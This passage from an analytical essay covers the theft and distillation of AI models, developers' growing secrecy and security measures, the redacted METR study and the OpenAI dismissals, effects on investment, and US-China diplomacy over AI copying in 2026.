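A firm that steals to gain market share has a much weaker case, because selling more subscriptions protects nobody's fundamental rights. It might argue that its workers need their jobs, but so do the workers at the company it robs. Bellaby compares this to stealing money to treat one patient when the theft makes someone else just as ill.

Bellaby's argument about bystanders does not fully explain why the firm acts wrongly. A company that invents a better product can also ruin a rival and put its staff out of work, and few people call that wrong. Bellaby replies that causing harm is morally different from allowing it, but the inventor causes harm too. The difference between the thief and the inventor must be how each gained the advantage, which returns us to the objections about property, promises and fairness. The argument is also weak when the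 victim barely suffers. Linwei Ding's lawyers said that Google had lost nothing, and if they were right, Ding's copying was wrong mainly because it was a breach of trust.

### Three acts compared

| Objection or excuse | Stealing weights | An employee taking documents | Distilling against terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Strong if work creates ownership; lapses if nobody can own information | Applies to the employer's records; lapses for the employee's own skill and experience | Weaker, because the distiller may have paid for the answers and trains its own model |
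| Broken promise or trust | Strong against an insider; an outside hacker promised nothing, but may have used deceit | Strongest here; may lapse if the documents reveal a serious danger and the employee reports it | Applies to whoever accepted the terms, and more strongly with false accounts; weaker if the terms are unfair |
| Free-riding | Strong if the thief competes with the developer; lapses if a state only studies the model | Applies once a competitor uses the documents; lapses if nobody does | Applies between competitors; weaker if one thinks the competition was already unfair |
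| Incentive to invent | Strong if the developer loses much of its lead; weak if an equal open-weight model is about to appear | Depends on whether the documents save a rival much time | Depends on how much of the lead the answers remove |
| Danger | Strongest here, because the thief can remove the safeguards | Usually weak for chip designs; stronger for dangerous research | Depends on which abilities the distiller copies and whether it adds safeguards |
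| A state's duty to protect its citizens | Could excuse defensive use against a grave and wrongful threat | Could excuse a state that recruits the employee for the same purpose; does not excuse a private start-up | Could excuse a state that studies a threat; does not excuse a firm seeking customers |

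## Effects on trust and investment

Developers guard against copying whether or not it is wrong, and their precautions affect customers, employees and researchers who had no part in it. Some of these effects are documented, such as companies publishing less than they once did. Others are only predicted, most notably that investors will stop funding research that rivals can take. The documented changes may also have other causes, since a developer that didn't fear theft would still have reason to hide its methods from competitors who read its papers.

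### What developers now withhold

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 75-page paper that gave the model's size, architecture and main sources of training data. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted all of these details. Developers have since withheld much more information.

| Date | What the developer withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI: the size, architecture, data and training method of GPT-4 | Competition and safety |
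| September 2024 | OpenAI: the full chain of thought of o1, its first reasoning model | User experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring the model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: some advanced models, from business customers who had not shown a government identity document | Some developers were breaking its usage rules |
| April 2025 (reported) | Google DeepMind: papers on commercially important AI, for up to six months | Staff told the Financial Times it was to keep Google's lead |
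| September 2025 | Anthropic: all its services, from companies mostly owned by Chinese firms | Pressure from the Chinese state, military use and distillation |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: much of the evidence behind an outside study of its research | It could speed up other developers |

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is the only restriction explicitly linked to copying. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning four months before it publicly accused anyone of distillation. It cited "competitive advantage" as a reason, which surely includes stopping rivals from training on that reasoning.

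The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers changed the questions in between. Some of the answers are very general. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic says it crawls the internet for public data, licenses other data and generates more with models. Competitors could learn almost nothing from this answer, and neither could writers who want to know whether Anthropic used their books.

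Anthropic's 2025 rule excludes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another country Anthropic does not serve. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore loses access even if it has never copied anything. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, one of the few public estimates of what such a precaution costs. The rule did not stop distillation through false accounts, and the largest campaigns Anthropic has reported came the following year.

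### The redacted study

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they cannot check the conclusion.

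Anthropic had also published a milder version of its findings that August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public risk report with the private one METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public report that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two, but in the private one it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. It still thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by July, even though the risk of catastrophe was still low.

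Secrecy around these reviews may be growing. METR had no specific redactions to comment on when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But the February report already relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR's autumn study went much deeper into the company's data, so there was more to redact.

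Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full text of METR's report on the company. Anthropic refused a week later. Writing for Anthropic, White (2026) acknowledged in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

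Byrne has the stronger argument. White explained why Anthropic could not publish the evidence, but a committee can read a document without publishing it. Every extra reader could leak the evidence, and Anthropic could reasonably ask for strict conditions, but it had already accepted that risk with METR's staff. The worry stated in White's letter is that other developers would learn from the evidence, which they could do lawfully once it was public. The letter doesn't mention theft or foreign spies.

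### Trust inside the laboratories

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up the screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage, and that the venture capital firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it funds to do the same. A year later the newspaper described how OpenAI divided its research into "tents". While the company was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. It had begun tightening security earlier but sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

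These changes are documented, as are newer measures at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, such as hiring former intelligence staff, but their effect on research is harder to determine. Restricting access to a project prevents other staff from stealing its contents, but it also prevents them from pointing out that another team already tried the same idea and failed. No laboratory has published a measurement of how much duplicated work this causes.

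Monitoring can also backfire. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under surveillance at work admitted to more rule-breaking, including theft of office equipment. Since this may be because employers monitor staff they already distrust, the researchers gave another 200 people some tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those people cheated more than the others. Thiel and his colleagues think people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The experiment is a reason to explain monitoring to staff and keep it fair, but a weak reason to leave model weights unguarded, because stealing them is very different from cheating on a small task.

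### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and that this had destroyed the trust its work depended on, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

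The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had shared.

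The two accounts are partly compatible. A person whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against employees who annoy it. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, which fits the researchers' account but is weak evidence for it, since many safety researchers do the same. The messages themselves would settle most of the dispute, along with evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes, but OpenAI holds both.

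The case shows how rules against leaks can end up covering the people who check a company's safety. It is not a case of theft, because nobody in the published accounts accuses the three of spying or helping a competitor. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. This is plausible but untested, and the researchers have a grievance, so a survey of OpenAI's remaining staff would be better evidence.

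### Scientists of Chinese origin

The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. By the end of 2021 MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the more than 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors charged many of the academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions but did not allege that they had stolen anything. Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, spent a year under indictment before prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022. The department closed the programme a month later. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had found no bias in its decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

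*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities from December 2021 to March 2022.

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States.
- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
- 45% of those who had received federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.
- 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

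Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer, so the first three figures are probably too high for the whole profession. Avoiding grants is the most worrying response, because it changes what scientists work on even if they never leave.

The researchers also used addresses on published papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures rose particularly fast after 2018. However, they were already rising before the China Initiative, as the pool of Chinese scientists grew and China offered better laboratories and salaries. The last two years of the count also coincided with the pandemic and a surge in anti-Asian violence.

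Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American life scientists during the National Institutes of Health's investigations into undisclosed foreign ties, which began in 2018. They compared researchers who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group became less productive, especially after accounting for how often their papers were cited. The pandemic is a less likely explanation because it disrupted both groups, although travel to China was harder than travel to most other places. This is the best evidence that suspicion of Chinese links damaged American research, but it concerns medicine and biology.

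The evidence for AI is more reassuring. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States. Very high salaries presumably helped to keep them, and those who stayed may still feel distrusted. The study also leaves out researchers who decided not to come. There were 265,919 Chinese students in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year, 4% fewer than the year before and well below the pre-pandemic peak of more than 370,000. Fear of suspicion may explain part of that fall, but so may cost, visa rules and better universities in China.

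Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic in 2025 but stayed in the American industry, moving to Google DeepMind. He left partly because of how Anthropic had explained a security measure. When it announced the bar on Chinese-owned customers, the company called China an adversarial nation. Yao wrote that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China was about 40% of his reason for leaving.

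Formal restrictions have also grown. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors some employees may need government authorisation to see certain technology or source code because of their nationality, even inside the United States. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 also restricts the transfer of some kinds of data to employees and investors with certain ties to China. Both restrictions apply regardless of what the person has done. Engineers who can't open the files their colleagues use are less useful to a team, so a manager might prefer to hire someone else. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at AI companies.

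### How theft could reduce investment

Theft can shorten the lead during which a developer earns back its costs. Variant's *License to Distill* quotes Anthropic's complaint that distillation gives competitors its abilities "in a fraction of the time". A developer has to account for that risk before it starts work.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and brings in $500 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it, and nothing after that. Rivals need six months to match it unaided, or four if they steal or distill. The developer then makes a $1 billion profit without theft and breaks even with it. A 30% chance of theft lowers the expected profit to 0.7 × $1 billion = $700 million.

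The developer would still go ahead, unless it could use the same chips and staff for something better. If it could make a safe $800 million by renting out the chips, expecting a 30% risk of theft would be enough to make it drop the model, even if no theft ever took place. Security that cut the risk to 15% would raise the model's expected profit to $850 million and make it worth building again, provided the security cost less than $50 million.

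The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In practice, customers don't all leave the day a rival catches up, because they have built software around one model and signed contracts. The rival may also catch up in four months without stealing anything, in which case theft would shorten the lead by less.

Copying can also increase spending. Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that companies with close rivals have a strong reason to invest, because a small advance lets them escape the competition. In their data, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. A developer whose latest model has lost its lead has to build the next one or lose its customers, so it may build more models even though it earns less from each. Theory alone therefore does not establish whether theft raises or lowers investment in AI.

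Some evidence from other industries suggests that legal protection encourages research. American states strengthened their trade-secret laws at different times, which let the economist Ivan Png compare states with and without the new laws. He found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending, mainly among large companies and in high technology. No such comparison exists for frontier AI developers, all of which face much the same threat.

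### What investors have done

Investment in AI has kept rising throughout the accusations of copying. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $240 billion on capital projects, including data centres, in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025, the year that began with OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed about $800 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Press reports had put the total raised at about $64 billion in mid-February, just before Anthropic published its first count of distillation of its models. More than half of that $141 billion therefore seems to have come from investors who could read that Chinese companies were copying Claude.

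This rules out the strongest prediction, that copying would scare investors away, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in the figures. If the four companies would have spent $410 billion in 2025 without any theft, nobody could detect the missing $10 billion. Investors may also have decided that a leading developer can stay ahead of its imitators, while becoming more reluctant to fund a small start-up whose only asset is one clever method. That reluctance would be hard to observe, because start-ups that fail to raise money seldom make the news.

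In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors to read its risk factors before buying. Zhou reports that these include attempts to copy, distill or reverse-engineer its models, which could let competitors launch cheaper products, and that the company calls model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. Companies list every danger they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Listing theft among so many risks is weak evidence that investors or Anthropic expect to lose much money from it.

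Spending on security is better evidence, because the company could have spent the money on something else. Developers do not normally publish their security budgets, but Anthropic said in May 2024 that 8% of its employees worked on security or related matters. Some of them would be needed anyway to protect customers' data and keep the service running. Even so, a developer that needs tents, guards and two-person approval has less left for research.

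The timing of events often makes it hard to use share prices to measure what investors think a theft costs. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, as investors responded to DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation two days later, so the fall was a reaction to cheap competition and to doubts about how many chips developers would need.

Something similar happened in a proven case of theft outside AI. American Superconductor, which made control systems for wind turbines, lost about 40% of its value in a day in April 2011, after its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, refused to accept deliveries. American Superconductor did not discover until that summer that Sinovel had obtained its source code from an employee, and a US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The theft did enormous harm because it let Sinovel do without its supplier, but investors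 reacted to the lost orders before anyone knew about the theft. The damage was so large because Sinovel had provided most of the company's revenue, whereas frontier AI developers sell to many thousands of companies.

### When theft gets the blame

Venture funding between the United States and China has collapsed, but much of the decline may have causes other than espionage. American venture investment in China fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. During that period, the Chinese government cracked down on its own technology companies, the pandemic stopped investors from visiting, and many expected the US government to restrict such deals. The American rules on investment in Chinese AI took effect in January 2025, after most of the fall, and their stated purpose is to avoid financing China's military and intelligence services.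 Fear of theft may have contributed to political support for them. The sanctions of October 2026 on entities tied to Linwei Ding, including the venture fund MiraclePlus, are directly connected to a theft, but they are too recent to have affected annual figures.

It would be easy to make the same mistake about Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew by about 45% over three months, which was slow by its standards, just after the largest distillation campaign it has reported. Mowshowitz offers more ordinary explanations: customers disliked several of its models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some businesses may buy less in summer. If copying were the cause, customers would be leaving for Qwen or Kimi, mainly for the tasks those models had learned from Claude.

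Export controls have interrupted Anthropic's business more visibly than any known theft. According to Zhou, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Controls and theft both give a developer reason to check its customers' identities, and a company that the law already requires to keep out certain buyers may present the same check as a defence against copying.

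Dates and comparison groups can usually help narrow down why a developer changed its practices. OpenAI stopped describing its models' architecture almost two years before it accused DeepSeek, so that accusation can't have been the cause. A precaution is more likely to be a response to distillation if only the victims adopt it than if it spreads to developers nobody has copied. Anthropic's own plans suggest that competition matters more to its spending than theft does. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company intends to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, which would be a reason to spend as much as possible even if nobody ever stole anything.

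## Effects on relations between states

A company that suspects copying can close accounts and hide its methods. Its government can impose sanctions, restrict exports and complain to another government, and the United States took all three steps against China in 2026. During the same period, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

| Date in 2026 | Accusations and restrictions | Meetings and agreements |
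|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | White House memorandum on distillation; formal message to Beijing | |
| May | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| July | White House accuses Moonshot of copying Claude Fable | |
| 8–9 September | Three US agencies name six Chinese companies; China threatens countermeasures | |
| 23–26 September | | Xi visits Washington; both governments announce an AI dialogue |
| 19–20 October | US sanctions five Chinese entities; China promises "necessary measures" | |
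| 9–17 November | China denies a spy plot against Nvidia's chief executive, who resigns; US tightens its chip rules | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### From the April memorandum to the September summit

The memorandum, NSTM-4, went to the heads of federal departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The State Department also reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later, and PBS (2026) reported an analyst's view that he might not want to upset Xi before the trip. That would explain why the memorandum promised only to explore penalties. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai still saw the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, which they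 attributed to American unease about China's open models.

In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, condemned "covert industrial distillation" but said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested this distinction could let Washington act against particular Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that American businesses use. Many of those models are Chinese. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models, according to Chen and Li, so sanctions on a company like Moonshot or Alibaba could also hurt American firms.

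China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory within a day. In a statement printed in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. The threat applied to future sanctions rather than to the advisory itself. The ministry also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

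Two weeks later Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also extended their trade-war truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's short announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), does not mention distillation.

### What the October sanctions forbid

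On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the company founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm that had backed it. It also sanctioned three other entities linked to MiraclePlus. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the law it used, lists a dozen penalties and requires the President to impose at least five on each entity. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, gives the five in this case:

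- The entity cannot use any property it has under American control, and nobody under American jurisdiction may deal with it, except to import goods.
- American banks may not lend it more than $10 million in any 12 months.
- Nobody may make foreign-exchange deals under American jurisdiction in which it has an interest.
- Banks may not make transfers under American jurisdiction in which it has an interest.
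- Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

The first penalty already bans most of what the other four ban. A temporary licence gives some existing business until 19 January 2027 to wind down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The sanctions may do little direct damage. Zhisuan never built a product, and the Treasury lists "RMB Fund I" and "II" as alternative names for two of the MiraclePlus funds. RMB is the Chinese currency, and a fund that raises and invests it inside China has little need of American banks. The Treasury normally extends a freeze to companies at least half owned by sanctioned entities, so start-ups in which MiraclePlus has a small stake should escape the freeze. But an American investor in one of them would have to avoid dealing with MiraclePlus as a fellow shareholder, and might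 invest elsewhere.

The State Department, which did not need a court's approval, found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, the day the law took effect. Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts did not prevent this finding, because the law does not require a foreign government to be involved. The law does require the theft to threaten American security, foreign policy or the economy, which is debatable here because Ding never managed to use what he took.

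The case against MiraclePlus is also weaker than the case against Ding. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake in the company, and Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Ding's application claimed experience with Google's internal technology. MiraclePlus therefore knew where he had worked. This does not establish that it knew he had copied documents, though the State Department may have unpublished evidence.

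China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" the next day and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It said China's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The statement defends China's AI industry as a whole but does not address what Ding did. The same article reports that the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on the espionage counts.

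None of the five sanctioned entities was among the six companies in the September advisory. The United States imposed the sanctions over the proven theft of Google's documents and did not take the step that China had threatened to respond to.

### A warm meeting in a bad month

The Shenzhen meeting came a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. China's foreign ministry had called the spying allegation a "smear" (Sorace 2026, *China denies spy plot targeting Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, calls allegations 'smear'*) and accused the United States of using the claims as a pretext for "technology blockades" (Ng 2026, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*). The episode may have made it easier to tighten American controls on advanced chips, but it cannot have been the original reason for them, since they date from 2022.

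New American chip rules followed on 16 November. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped selling its H200 chips in China, ending an arrangement that gave the US government 25% of the proceeds (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so it is unclear whether the scandal, the rules or something else led to the decision.

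Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and on keeping the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

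### Cause, symptom or bargaining chip?

The accusations in 2026 probably did not badly damage relations, because neither government cancelled meetings or dropped agreements in response. China had reacted more strongly in May 2014, when it suspended a joint working group on cyber security after US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. This time, the AI dialogue came less than three weeks after the advisory, and the airport welcome came a month after the sanctions. Relations might have been warmer without the accusations, but the leaders had larger interests in trade, rare earths and the war with Iran.

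Bad relations can also lead to accusations. In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, saying it was protecting American intellectual property, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu. The two countries were already quarrelling over the pandemic, trade and Hong Kong. Bad relations explain the 2026 accusations poorly, because those became more detailed while the leaders grew friendlier. The companies' own discoveries explain the timing better, since Anthropic published its first count of distillation two months before the White House memorandum.

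The idea that accusations are bargaining chips has more support. A president can bargain with optional sanctions, as Just Security argued about the House bill. The memorandum and the advisory also each came out in the three weeks before a summit. However, Trump and Xi planned four meetings between May and December, so almost a third of the days from April onwards fell in the three weeks before one. Two of the year's four main American accusations about copying came in those periods, and chance alone would produce at least two more than a third of the time.

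Neither government has announced an offer to drop an accusation in exchange for something, which would be better evidence of bargaining. The State Department said the law required it to impose the October sanctions, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That makes the sanctions poorly suited to bargaining, although the law lets the President waive them.

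Different officials may have had different goals. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* (2026) reported divisions in Trump's cabinet over how to deal with American chips reaching China. A security agency can publish a warning because it believes it, while the White House prepares a summit for other reasons.

### What China says the United States took

In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied executives' emails and the source code of some products. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army, and how to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them. China's foreign ministry demanded an explanation.

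The evidence that the NSA broke into Huawei is stronger than the evidence for most accusations against China, because it comes from the NSA's own documents. The United States has said it gave no secrets to American companies, but Huawei lost control of its code either way.

China has made several further charges:

| Date | Accusation against the United States | Alleged victim |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | NSA hackers stole data from a university | Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research |
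| December 2024 | A US intelligence agency was suspected of stealing trade secrets | A materials research institute and a large energy and technology company, both unnamed |
| April 2025 | Three NSA agents took part in attacks on a sports event | The Asian Winter Games in Harbin |
| October 2025 | The NSA hacked the centre that keeps China's official time | The National Time Service Center |

Chinese investigators published technical details in some of these cases, but outsiders could not examine the victims' computers. The NSA said in 2025 that it neither confirms nor denies such reports. The 2024 accusation is the most relevant to AI because it concerns trade secrets. But the Chinese authorities did not say that any American company had received the secrets, so they gave no more proof of the alleged theft's purpose than American agencies usually do.

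China also guards its own AI know-how. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at the request of the United States. DeepSeek reportedly made some staff hand over their passports.

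Beijing also intervened when Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company whose founders had moved it from China to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it. Nobody had accused Meta of theft, but a purchase can transfer a team's knowledge more completely than theft can, so a government that fears losing its lead has reason to block both.

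### Did the 2015 promise work?

In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not support hacking to steal trade secrets for companies. In the weeks before, American officials had told reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from such hacking, and Xi had sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. The accusation, backed by the threat of sanctions, seems to have helped the United States get this agreement.

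The security firm FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It counted about 60 successful break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Within a month of the promise, another security firm, CrowdStrike, said it had seen hackers linked to the Chinese government try to break into seven American technology and drug companies.

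Other factors could also have reduced the count. The charges against the five officers in May 2014 may have embarrassed the army. Xi's anti-corruption campaign threatened soldiers who hacked companies for extra money, and at the end of 2015 he reorganised the army's hacking units. Some of the work then passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to detect. FireEye could count only what it detected, so better concealment may explain part of the decline.

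By 2018 American officials thought the promise had failed. The US Trade Representative concluded that the thefts had continued. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he acknowledged that attacks had fallen sharply after 2015. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that managed other firms' computers. China denied the charges. The trade war had started that July, and China may have stopped keeping the promise because it no longer expected good relations in return. It is also possible that China never fully kept it.

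Observers disagree about whether the promise was a limited success, partly because some wanted less hacking and others wanted an end to it. Breaches are also hard to prove because the promise covers only hacking meant to help companies. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor that operated from 2018 until June 2026 and whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Most of its targets were public bodies, including NASA, the US Senate and Department of Energy laboratories, and spying on those does not break the promise.

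Most of the distillation dispute also falls outside the promise, which covers theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. The American agencies wrote only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns.

### Does theft speed up a race?

One theory is that theft makes a technological race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, its rival does no safety testing, and each month of testing delays the leader's model by a month. The leader can test for almost six months and still finish first. If the rival steals enough to save two months, the leader has less than four months for testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the same pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, a leader whose rival would do anything to win can take only as much care as its lead allows.

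The argument is sound if finishing first is worth almost everything, but it is less clear that Chinese copying has had this effect so far. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2023 and 2024, mostly before the campaigns that American agencies describe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also one another's closest competitors, so they would have to hurry even if every Chinese laboratory closed. Political talk of a race can add to the pressure, as when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, but that race does not depend on theft either.

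The atomic bomb is a better-documented example. President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Spies had brought that test forward by a year or two, so theft sped up the arms race. But Truman was responding mainly to the Soviet bomb, and he would have faced the same decision somewhat later without the spies.

Expecting theft could also slow down the leader in AI development. If a rival will copy each new model within weeks, finishing a model early brings little advantage, and the leader may do better to spend the time on security.

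### Secrecy and sabotage

Fear of theft can harm relations between states even when nothing more is stolen. In 1946, soon after Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist, the US Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the American bomb. The two countries did not fully resume cooperation until 1958.

Allies have complained about AI for similar reasons. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a new model before release, which made some British officials fear that American companies were following their government's protectionism. American export restrictions in June had covered every other country, including Britain. Trump has ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next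 Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

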